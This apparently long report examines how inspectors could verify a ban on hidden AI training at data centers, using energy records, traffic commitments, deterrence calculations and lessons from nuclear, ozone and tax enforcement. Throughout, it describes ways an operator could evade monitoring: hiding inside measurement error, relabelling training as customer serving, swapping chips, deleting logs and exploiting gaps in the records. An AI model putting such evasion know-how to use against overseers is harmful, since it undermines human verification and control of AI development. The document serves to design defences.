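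A long record also lets inspectors compare a site with its own past. Suppose the site serves 7 million tokens a second at 1.2 joules per token, and the operator starts training on seven idle racks. Energy use rises by 10 percent, to 1.32 joules per reported token. An inspector who can predict energy per token only to within 10 percent has to accept the new figure. But if the site's figure normally varies by about 2 percent from day to day, the rise is five times the usual variation. The inspector doesn't need to know whether 1.2 joules was efficient, because the comparison is between two periods at the same site.

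Comparing measurements with past ones detects only changes, so it misses hidden work that was already running when monitoring began. Inspectors should therefore measure the first weeks especially carefully, with the supposedly idle racks disconnected or filled with random data. Honest operators also change their models, chips and software. They would have to declare each change, and inspectors might then need a new reference period. An operator that declared changes unusually often would leave inspectors little history for comparison.

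### Commitments before samples

Random checks work only if the operator hands over its commitments before it learns what the inspector will choose. If the inspector plans to examine 300 of the example site's 1.44 billion daily replies, an operator that knew the list in advance would need only those 300 to be genuine. When the operator has to commit first, any false reply could be among the ones the inspector examines.

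The same rule could cover other records. Each hour, the operator could commit to its token counts, job log, customer list and invoices. When foreign customers' logs arrived a month later, the operator could no longer change those records to match. Both sides need to agree on when each commitment arrived. The design in the system overview has the tap send no time stamps, because their last digits could carry hidden messages, so the operator and the inspector each record the arrival time themselves.

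Commitments also let inspectors recheck old records with better software. A forger who knows today's tests can design records to pass them, but the overview points out that the forger would also have to predict which patterns future software will find. Rechecking works only if the operator keeps the underlying data for years.

Hourly commitments prevent an operator from inventing a customer after seeing where its other records disagree. They don't make the records true, because an operator could invent a customer on the first day and commit to that customer's orders every hour.

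### False alarms

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose inspectors run five independent checks a day at an honest site, and each gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. The site would then produce 5 × 365 × 0.01, or about 18, false alarms a year. A hundred honest sites would produce about 1,800 a year, or five a day.

Inspectors could raise the alarm threshold for each check, or act only when two checks raise an alarm on the same day. The table compares these rules for a violation that three of the five checks can each detect 60 percent of the time at the original threshold. It assumes the readings follow a bell curve.

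| Rule | False alarms a year at one honest site | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Any check, 1 percent false alarms each | 18 | 94 percent |
| Any check, 0.1 percent false alarms each | 1.8 | 66 percent |
| Two or more checks on the same day, 1 percent each | 0.36 | 65 percent |

The two-check rule catches almost as many violations as the stricter threshold, with one fifth of the false alarms. But it depends on mismatches with innocent causes being independent, and often they won't be. When a provider releases a new model, the bytes per token, the energy per token and the share of cached prompts may all change at once. The rule is also nearly useless against relabelled training, where only the customer records might disagree, so inspectors would also need to act on a strong alarm from a single record.

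Joint tests can use readings that would not raise an alarm alone. Inspectors could convert each record's result into the factor 1 ÷ (2√p) from the earlier test of repeated power readings, where p is the chance that an honest site would give a result at least as unusual. They could then multiply the factors across records and days. If all five records had p = 0.04 on the same day, none would raise an alarm at a 1 percent threshold, but each would contribute a factor of 2.5, for a product of about 98. A second day like that would raise the product above 9,500, well past an alarm level of 1,000. Multiplying across the five records is valid only if their honest errors are independent. If the errors might share a cause, inspectors can safely use the average of the day's factors instead, which here is only 2.5.

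An alarm is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because cheating is probably rare. Suppose one of 100 sites is cheating on a given day. If any single check can raise an alarm, about five honest sites are also flagged that day, so a flagged site has only about a 16 percent chance of being the cheater. Under the two-check rule, the chance is 87 percent, but it falls to 6 percent if only one site cheats on one day in every hundred.

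Inspectors can therefore use an alarm to decide where to look next. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for clarification, which takes little effort. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors can temporarily sample more of the suspicious site's work and interview more of its staff. The operator bears part of this burden, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order. Later steps would let tests reveal more information or allow more people to see the operator's declarations.

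Each step removes false alarms but may also lose some real violations. If a request for clarification clears 90 percent of false alarms, the site with 18 alarms a year would face about two focused investigations a year. If those investigations clear 90 percent of the remaining false alarms, one would proceed to the next step only about once in five years. But if a cheater also has a 10 percent chance of explaining away a real violation at each of the two steps, the chance of catching it falls from 94 percent to 76 percent.

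### Sheltering behind ambiguity

An operator may be able to exploit a process that gives it time to explain mismatches. The operator could keep each mismatch small enough to have an innocent explanation and blame a different cause each time, such as the weather, a software update or a broken disk. The prohibited run takes 30 racks only 32 hours, so it could be over before the operator has answered the first inquiry.

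To counter this, inspectors should count the alarms they have cleared. An honest site expected to produce 18 alarms a year has less than a 1 percent chance of producing 30 or more, if the alarms are independent. A total that high would justify an investigation even if each explanation were believable. Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing a partial penalty, or imposing a penalty with some probability, to deter operators from building up a large violation from several ambiguous ones. This would sometimes punish honest operators, who might refuse to join an agreement that allowed it.

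In urgent cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off the suspicious racks while they investigate. Turning off 30 racks that each earn about $86,000 a day would cost an honest operator $2.6 million a day. An agreement might therefore compensate operators whom the investigation clears.

The inspector could misuse ambiguity too. A rival government's device could cause faults on purpose, either to justify a more intrusive visit or to leak secret information, since the presence or absence of a fault can carry one bit. The system overview recommends that both sides agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

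### When the risk is enough to deter cheating

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation if the risk of getting caught deters operators. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formalizes this idea in cryptography, for parties who compute a joint result without revealing their private data to each other. A covert adversary is a party that is willing to break the rules but doesn't want to get caught.

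Their method has a deterrence factor, ε. If a party's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties detect the cheating with probability at least ε × p. The bound includes p because a party can be caught only when it cheats, so a party that cheats in one run out of 100 can be caught only in that run.

How large ε needs to be depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, work this out. Let H be the value of honest behavior to the operator, C the value of cheating successfully, and F the value of the outcome when someone catches it. The expected value of cheating is

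εF + (1 − ε)C

Honesty is the better choice when this is less than H, which means

ε > (C − H) ÷ (C − F)

Suppose an operator gains 0 from honesty and 100 from a secret model that goes undetected, but loses 30 if caught. To deter cheating, the probability of detection, ε, has to be above 100 ÷ 130, or 77 percent. Three independent checks with a combined detection rate of 93.6 percent would deter the operator. If it believed its risk was only 75 percent, because someone might control all three records, it would cheat. If the loss from being caught were 300, a risk of just over 25 percent would be enough to deter it.

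The calculation changes if the operator can keep what it gained after being caught. The strongest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition requires that a party gain nothing from an attempt that the others detect. They compare letting a detected cheater keep the gain to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. In the example, if inspectors discover the training only after the operator has hidden a copy of the model, and that copy is still worth 50, then F is 50 − 30, or 20, and the operator does better by cheating even if detection is certain. The agreement would need a larger penalty, or inspectors would have to detect the training before it finished.

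Repeated cheating is riskier. If each secret run has a 25 percent chance of being detected, an operator that needs ten has about a 6 percent chance of completing them all unnoticed. This assumes the risks are independent. If the first run succeeded because the government controlled the records, the next nine would probably succeed for the same reason.

### When a flag does not prove guilt

Deterrence also depends on whether detection leads to a penalty, and a statistical mismatch may not persuade anyone to impose one. Aumann and Lindell require that their method almost never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, a party that had cheated could blame a fault in the method. Their example is a party that should send a random 0 or 1 but always sends 1. A single 1 does not prove cheating, because an honest party would send it half the time.

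A high power reading has the same weakness. Checks that give false alarms 1 percent of the time can't meet Aumann and Lindell's requirement, so they can't supply the ε in the deterrence condition unless another method confirms what they find. Replay of committed traffic comes closer. The system overview separates three ways in which a replay check can go wrong:

- If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, or the data doesn't match, the operator has failed the check.
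- If the data matches but rerunning the work gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so inspectors have to investigate.
- If the computers that the two sides use for the check disagree with each other, they release no result, and the disagreement itself needs an investigation.

Even an inspector who is certain of a violation may be unable to convince other governments. Asharov and Orlandi point out that a party could invent evidence to damage the other's reputation, so outsiders can't tell a real accusation from a false one. This weakens the penalty for getting caught and raises the ε needed for deterrence. In their method, detection produces a signed certificate that anyone can check. A dishonest accuser can't create one against an innocent party, and the certificate reveals none of the accuser's private data.

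Evidence from the network tap could have some of these qualities, because both sides receive the same signed hashes and the operator can check them as they arrive. A reading from the inspector's own meter is easier to dispute. To make it harder to dispute, both sides could sign each reading when they receive it, or a meter from a third country could measure the same cable.

An operator could also refuse to answer once it sees that a check will expose it. Asharov and Orlandi's method prevents a party from refusing only the challenges that would expose it, by making it supply answers to all possible challenges before it learns which one the other side has chosen. Doing this for every reply from a data center would be impractical, so an agreement would have to treat refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements provide a precedent for this. The operator should not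 be excused by claiming that a computer crashed, either. Aumann and Lindell argue that parties can save their data to disk at each step, which would make an unrecoverable crash at the critical moment highly suspicious.

Proof that hidden training took place may not show whether the cloud provider, a customer who rented the chips, or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations, since they should notice them before an international inspector does. Inspectors would then have reason to suspect the party named in a prompt report, or the provider or government if no report came. But a government that expected inspectors to discover the training could report one of its own companies first and present itself as a victim. Inspectors would then have to find out when the government first knew about the training, and the government's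 own records would be poor evidence of that.

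## Cross-checks in arms control and environmental treaties

Inspectors under earlier treaties have repeatedly had to decide whether to believe a government's own records. Some exposed a false declaration by finding a second record that contradicted it. Others compared everything they were shown, found no serious mismatch, and missed a weapons program.

### Balancing the books at nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, much as a warehouse does of its stock, and inspectors check them with measurements of their own. At the end of each period the operator measures everything on site and calculates

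material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 7,500 and ships 7,400. It should have 600 left. If the measured stock is 590, 10 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" and uses as its detection goal.

At a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other number needs an explanation. A plant that handles powders and liquids rarely gets zero, because every measurement has an error and some of the material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2 percent of the material at uranium enrichment plants and 1 percent at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It expects 4 percent for stores of scrap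 and 25 percent for stores of waste.

These percentages sound small, but at a large plant they amount to a lot of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × material processed between inventories

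The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645. If inspectors raise an alarm when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, a plant with no real loss will trigger it 5 percent of the time. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors for inspectors to detect it 95 percent of the time. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing roughly 7,500 kilograms of plutonium. A standard error of 1 percent is 75 kilograms, so the alarm would sound at about 123 kilograms, and the smallest reliably detectable loss would be 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly inventories would reduce that to about 20 kilograms by the same simple calculation, but this is still too much, and the plant would have to stop work each time to measure its stock.

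The same arithmetic applies to compute accounting. If inspectors could account for chip time with an error of 1 percent, a site with 100,000 H100s could still hide about 2.4 million chip-hours a month, enough for eight runs of the size the draft agreement prohibits. The energy predictions described earlier had errors several times larger than 1 percent.

Lyman collected cases in which a plant's accounts did not balance.

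| Plant | Plutonium missing from the accounts | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel plant at Tokai, Japan | About 69 kg by 1994 | Operator recovered most of it from its equipment by late 1996 |
| Reprocessing plant at Tokai, Japan | 206 kg between 1977 and 2003 | Japan attributed all but 59 kg to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay |
| Sellafield, United Kingdom | 29.6 kg in the audit published in 2005 | Operator said that no material had left its plants |
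| Thorp plant at Sellafield | About 190 kg in 2004–2005 | Staff found that a broken pipe had been leaking for months |

The operator of the Tokai fuel plant said the missing plutonium was stuck inside its equipment, and it had an instrument to measure the deposits without removing them. But the instrument's uncertainty was about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms out of 69, so even a perfect match would not have ruled out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA knew that cutting the equipment open and measuring the deposits directly would settle the matter, but it could only ask the operator to do so. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment.

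The accounts worked better at Thorp, where several safety instruments were malfunctioning and the staff who kept the nuclear accounts found the first sign of a leaking pipe. They noticed that less material was arriving in a measuring tank than the incoming fuel should have contained. By then the pipe had been leaking for about eight months. A comparison that slow can eventually find a large loss, but it is too slow to catch the prohibited training run at the worked site before it finishes, because the run takes only 32 hours.

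### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992, and on 4 May the government declared its nuclear material. It said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, and extracted a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors could compare this account with the material. Plutonium has several isotopes, versions of the element with different weights, and their proportions change the longer the fuel stays in a reactor. Reprocessing splits the fuel into plutonium and liquid waste, and both keep traces of the fuel's history. If North Korea had reprocessed one batch of fuel, the reactor's records, the plutonium and the waste should all have matched that batch.

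According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992. The plutonium matched neither North Korea's declared history of the fuel nor the waste. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". The waste implied that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and the plutonium implied that there was waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested several rounds of reprocessing instead of one.

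North Korea had a strong incentive to keep its account consistent, and it controlled the reactor, the plant and the records. But it had submitted its declaration before the inspectors took their samples, and it could not change the isotopes in those samples afterwards. An AI operator that had committed to a record of its network traffic would be in a similar position.

Blix told the Council that analysis of the samples could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, the inspectors needed the rest of the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said extracting each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste.

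Satellite pictures from another government showed two places where the waste might be. One was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992, when they saw a single storey with some military equipment in it. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, the pictures showed someone covering what looked like a waste store with earth, erasing the road and planting trees.

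North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site. It said that the sites were military and objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded access, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. On 1 April the IAEA's governing board found that North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement.

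The IAEA based that finding on North Korea's refusal to give access, so it did not have to prove that any particular amount of plutonium was missing. The finding is a precedent for treating an AI operator's refusal to give access as a violation, even when inspectors can't tell how much hidden training a mismatch represents.

### South Africa's enrichment records

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after running an enrichment plant for 15 years without international inspection. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs, and leaves behind depleted uranium, called tails. The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. VERTIC (2021), a treaty verification research group, describes this as the only practical attempt to verify how much an enrichment program had produced outside international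 safeguards.

In principle the answer follows from a balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched products + uranium-235 in the tails

The problem was the tails, which contained a lot of uranium-235 and which nobody had measured carefully. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put their mass at about 370,600 kilograms and their average uranium-235 content at 0.456 percent. They therefore contained about 1,690 kilograms of uranium-235, more than twice as much as the highly enriched uranium did. The standard error of the average was 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors who allowed two standard errors would have had to accept a mismatch of 526 kilograms, about 21 times the 25 kilograms that count as a significant quantity.

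South Africa said that the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of this. Even so, it could have been as much as 105 kilograms, or four significant quantities. The balance could not show whether South Africa was hiding anything.

The measurements were poor because the plant's managers had put a low financial value on depleted uranium and had kept accounts mainly to follow the valuable product, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). AI companies have a similar incentive. They count every token they bill for, but they have less reason to keep good records of idle chips, free use and failed jobs, where an operator might hide training.

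The inspectors therefore turned to the plant's operating logs, which South Africa had kept in detail since the mid-1970s, although the rules required it to keep only five years' worth. The logs showed which stages of the plant had been running, under what conditions, and what had gone in and come out. They also included electricity use from 1980 onward. The inspectors could use these records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, without relying on the tails.

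Two of the inspectors describe the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. One of them reconstructed 15 years of operation with a hand calculator. He said he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own, so he could not have adjusted his estimate to match it.

All the logs came from the party under inspection, and a government could have forged them. The inspectors gave samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated them independently and all got the same result. The inspector who read the logs also came to recognize the habits of individual operators, and he doubted that anyone could fake those over 15 years of entries. Job logs from a data center would offer less protection against forgery, because software writes them and they contain no handwriting or aging ink.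 Hourly commitments could at least prove when the operator made each entry.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that further study of the logs had substantially reduced the discrepancy, and that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. By then inspectors had made 22 trips to South Africa. Waldo Stumpf, who had chaired the committee that dismantled the country's bombs, recalled in a 1995 lecture that the comparison took 21 months. He also complained of unnecessary international pressure during the work, although his government had invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time, "within reason". The method would probably have failed without that cooperation, because the inspectors needed the plant's scientists to explain unusual losses in its chemical processes.

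The first round of checks also missed South Africa's past weapons program. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of missing material. The following March, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart before it joined the treaty. The Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that neither the original declaration nor the IAEA's first report had mentioned a weapons program.

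The material accounts had been right, because South Africa had melted down the bombs and declared the uranium, but they did not show what the uranium had been for. The inspectors had even visited the site in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa had prepared for nuclear tests, where they saw a corrugated metal building. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. According to Stumpf, South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed there in 1987 over one of two test shafts.

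South Africa's silence did not break the treaty, which did not require it to declare a program that had already ended. But relabelling training would exploit the same weakness in accounts that record only quantities. Doubts about South Africa arose from comparing quantity with purpose. One of the inspectors told PNNL that the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could have needed.

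### Iraq's growth media and a false medical explanation

Iraq's biological weapons program is the closest parallel to an operator who passes off training as serving, because Iraq had a civilian explanation for everything inspectors could see. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Iraq admitted only to a small program of biological research for military purposes and denied ever producing biological weapons.

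UNSCOM asked foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq. Their records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, in the late 1980s. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospitals, which use it to diagnose infections.

Hospital use was far too small to support that explanation. UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraqi hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted almost two centuries, but the medium spoils after a few years. Hospitals also buy growth medium in small containers because it deteriorates once opened, but Iraq had bought it in large drums. Inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes, which Iraq said it had sent to regional hospitals and lost in the unrest after the war.

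In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk. It still denied putting them into weapons, and admitted doing so only in August, after the official who had overseen its weapons programs defected to Jordan.

Iraq could falsify its own hospital records but not the sales ledgers of European companies. The gap between sales and estimated hospital use was also so wide that the tolerance hardly mattered. Even if the estimate had been ten times too low, the medium would still have lasted about 20 years. Most of the comparisons proposed for data centers involve differences of 10 or 30 percent, and an inspector has to know honest behavior very well to interpret those.

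Inspectors can still use the method on individual customers, since a false purpose often implies a number they can check. Suppose an operator generates 125 billion tokens of training material and records them as replies from a retailer's customer-service assistant. At 600 tokens each, that makes about 208 million replies. Inspectors could ask how many customers the retailer has and how often they write to it. A careful cheat would choose a cover story that implies no obvious limit on the amount of text, such as a research company that claims to need as much as it can afford.

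### Estimating Soviet enrichment from electricity

Analysts were using electricity to estimate secret industrial activity long before anyone proposed it for AI. In the 1950s the United States wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making, and the Soviet government declared nothing. The method of the time, gaseous diffusion, used enormous amounts of power, so an analyst who knew the power supply could estimate the output:

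enrichment work = electricity supplied ÷ electricity needed per unit of work

In 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* printed a photograph of the control room of the power grid in the Urals, where one of the enrichment plants stood. *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), by the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how a colleague who had worked for a Boston electricity company reconstructed the grid from the display on the control room wall. By comparing the display with other fragments of published information about power stations and transmission lines, the colleague could estimate how much electricity was going to the nuclear sites.

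Even a fairly good estimate of the power supply could produce a badly wrong estimate of enriched uranium, because analysts had to guess how much of the electricity went to enrichment and how efficiently the plant used it. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to replace diffusion with centrifuges, and American intelligence was slow to find out. Diffusion needs about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each standard unit of enrichment work, compared with about 50 for a modern centrifuge plant. The early Soviet centrifuges were less efficient than modern ones, but an analyst who kept using the diffusion figure could still have underestimated output by a large factor.

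A power reading can mislead AI inspectors in the same way if the operator changes its equipment. Suppose inspectors have measured the energy a site's chips use per token, and the operator secretly replaces those chips with ones that use a quarter as much. The operator could then produce all the declared tokens with a quarter of the power and use the rest for training, without changing the meter reading. To prevent this, inspectors need to know which chips are in the racks.

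Checking the equipment can also be difficult. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors who came to check on the servers were shown non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while the real machines had already left the country. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs, check the labels for tampering, and confirm the identities of the people showing them around.

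### CFC-11 in the atmosphere

Countries in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, report each year how much they produce of the chemicals it controls. One of these chemicals is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero from 2006, and the treaty has banned nearly all production worldwide since 2010.

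Scientists can check the total without asking any government, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for about 50 years. Air samples from remote stations show how much of it there is, and a balance gives the emissions:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed naturally each year

With no new production, CFC-11 emissions should have fallen slowly as old foam and refrigerators leaked what remained in them. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the concentration had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the ten years before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. They considered whether changes in air circulation or faster leakage from old products could explain the rise, and concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

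Old foam provided an innocent explanation for some emissions, as inefficient serving does in an energy comparison. Since nobody knew exactly how much the foam leaked, a cheat could hide within the uncertainty. The violation became visible because emissions rose when they should have kept falling under every innocent explanation.

The global total did not show where the gas came from. To find out, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used two stations close to the likely sources, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the team used computer models of the weather to trace those bursts to their origin. In 2019 the team reported that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This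 explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The team could not locate the rest, partly because large areas of the world are too far from any station.

Investigators on the ground supplied the explanation in 2018, when the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. China's government then stepped up its factory inspections. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before 2013.

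The comparison succeeded because the CFC-11 drifted out of China, and no factory owner or official there could alter air samples taken in Hawaii or on Jeju. But it was slow. The first publication came about five years after the increase began, and in that time the manufacturers put a large amount of new CFC-11 into foam that will leak for decades.

Hidden training produces nothing comparable. Its heat might be visible from space, but the heat from serving models looks the same. Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite imagery and espionage, to reveal the broad shape of a country's computing and power infrastructure. They think these methods are of limited use for checking rules about particular computations, which other states can't reliably observe from outside.

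### Iraq before 1991

For years before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel there against Iraq's declarations and found all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. It built an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya and did some of the work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter. The IAEA learned the scale of the program only after Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had given inspectors far wider powers.

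The accounts had balanced because they covered only what Iraq had declared. Measuring the reactor fuel more precisely would not have helped, since Iraq was enriching uranium that was not in those accounts. The inspectors interviewed by PNNL recall that the IAEA afterwards began to distinguish whether everything in a declaration was there (correctness) from whether anything was missing from it (completeness). Until then the IAEA had mostly checked for correctness. North Korea and South Africa were among the first countries where it also investigated completeness.

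An inspector at a data center could make the same mistake. If the taps and meters cover only 100 of a building's 110 racks, every comparison in the earlier sections could match while the other ten racks are used for training. Inspectors would have to start with something that serves the whole building, such as its main power cable and cooling system, and then account for every room. Even then, they would miss a second building down the road. The IAEA has responded to that problem by collecting information from outside its inspections, such as the satellite pictures of North Korea, and by pressing for access to undeclared sites.

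### Losing the record

A comparison also fails if one of the records disappears. In May 1994, during the dispute over its plutonium, North Korea began to unload the fuel from its reactor. The fuel was the best remaining evidence. Inspectors could have measured selected rods whose position in the reactor they knew to determine how long the fuel had been there, and therefore whether North Korea had already removed and reprocessed an earlier load. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a letter in which Blix warned that almost half the fuel was already out, in a pattern that prevented inspectors from taking the necessary steps. He wrote that within days they would lose the chance to set rods aside for later measurement, and therefore the ability to verify how much plutonium the country had produced.

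North Korea removed the evidence faster than diplomats could negotiate over it, so it didn't have to forge anything. An AI operator could do the same by deleting job logs or wiping disks while it discussed an inspector's questions. Inspectors would therefore need the right to freeze records as soon as a mismatch appeared, before anyone had established its cause.

When inspectors lose their own records, they may be unable to fill the gap later, as happened in Iran. The IAEA uses cameras and seals to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning it can be sure nothing has changed since its last measurement. Its cameras in Iran recorded workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. The IAEA later said that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and key parts Iran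 had produced, and that it would not be able to restore it.

The IAEA's rules allow for broken seals and failed cameras. The agency says such a fault does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material again. Where that would be difficult, they normally install two independent systems in case one fails. Measuring again only works if the stock is still there. After a gap in the record, inspectors can weigh the uranium in a storeroom, but they can't count centrifuge parts that left a workshop while nobody was watching.

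Inspectors can lose access even to the stock of material. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended most cooperation with the IAEA. The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In November 2025 it reported that it had not been able to verify that material for five months.

Computation is more like the centrifuge parts than the uranium, because a finished operation leaves no material to measure and the finished model fits on a disk that anyone could carry out of the building. If the power meter and the network tap at the site in the worked example both stopped recording for 32 hours, 30 racks could complete a prohibited run in that time, and repairing the instruments would not reveal it. The shutdown suggested earlier for urgent investigations could therefore apply whenever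 monitoring fails, which would also give honest operators a reason to protect the inspectors' equipment.

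## Cross-checks in taxation and financial auditing

There are few treaty cases, and none had a control group. Tax authorities deal with thousands of people and firms, so they can check some, leave others alone, and measure the difference. Corporate frauds add cases in which a company kept its own books and knew outsiders were examining them.

### Income that someone else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen et al., 2011) describes an experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

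The Danish authority learns about most income from third parties, such as employers who report wages and banks that report interest. People report the rest themselves, including most earnings from self-employment. The working paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3 percent for third-party-reported income and 37 percent for self-reported income. The rates changed in a later version, but the published paper found the same contrast. The threat letters also raised self-reported income without affecting third-party-reported income.

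Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so the working paper's rates imply that people evaded tax on only about 2 percent of the total. Nearly nine tenths of that evasion came from the 5 percent of income that no third party reported.

The study randomized who was audited, but not what kind of income they had. People who want to evade tax may choose self-employment, and auditors probably miss some cash earnings. The gap between 0.3 and 37 percent is therefore not a pure measure of the effect of third-party reporting.

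In an AI data center, tokens sold to independent customers who keep their own logs resemble wages. Free, bundled and internal use resembles self-employment income, because only the operator reports it. An AI inspector can't tolerate the 2 percent loss that a tax office can. If independent customers confirmed 95 percent of the output at the site in the worked example, the operator could invent the other 5 percent and train on five racks, finishing the run in eight days.

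### How a buyer's receipt checks the seller

Value-added tax, or VAT, gives the buyer a reason to keep evidence against the seller. Each firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases, at a rate of 19 percent in Chile. Suppose a mill sells flour to a baker for $100, and the baker sells the bread for $250. The mill owes $19, ignoring its own purchases, and the baker owes 19 percent of $150, or $28.50. To deduct the $100, the baker needs a receipt from the mill, and that receipt proves the mill's sale. If the two agreed to hide the sale, the mill would save $19 and the baker would pay $19 more, so together they would gain nothing.

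The chain of cross-checks breaks at the final sale to a consumer. Someone who buys bread for dinner can't deduct it and has no use for a receipt, so the baker can leave the sale off the books without anyone's help. Evasion can then spread back up the chain to suppliers, because a baker who hides sales can also leave some flour purchases off the books.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested the effect of an audit threat with the Chilean tax authority. The authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Over the next four months, the median VAT payment was 7.6 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A letter about the authority's website had no such effect, so the increase came from the threat rather than from receiving official mail.

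The response depended on who the buyer was. Among firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the chance that a firm declared more consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor can find a hidden sale more easily when the buyer has a receipt, so a firm that had been hiding both kinds should have corrected its sales to other firms first. The weak response suggests that firms had been hiding few of those sales. This evidence is indirect, since the two kinds of sale differ in other ways.

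Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books, which tax officials saw only during an audit. The possibility of a comparison alone apparently deterred many firms, but not all. Pomeranz's second experiment involved 5,600 small, mostly rural firms with suspicious returns. Many had reported costs above their sales month after month without going out of business, although the law required the same receipts from them as from other firms.

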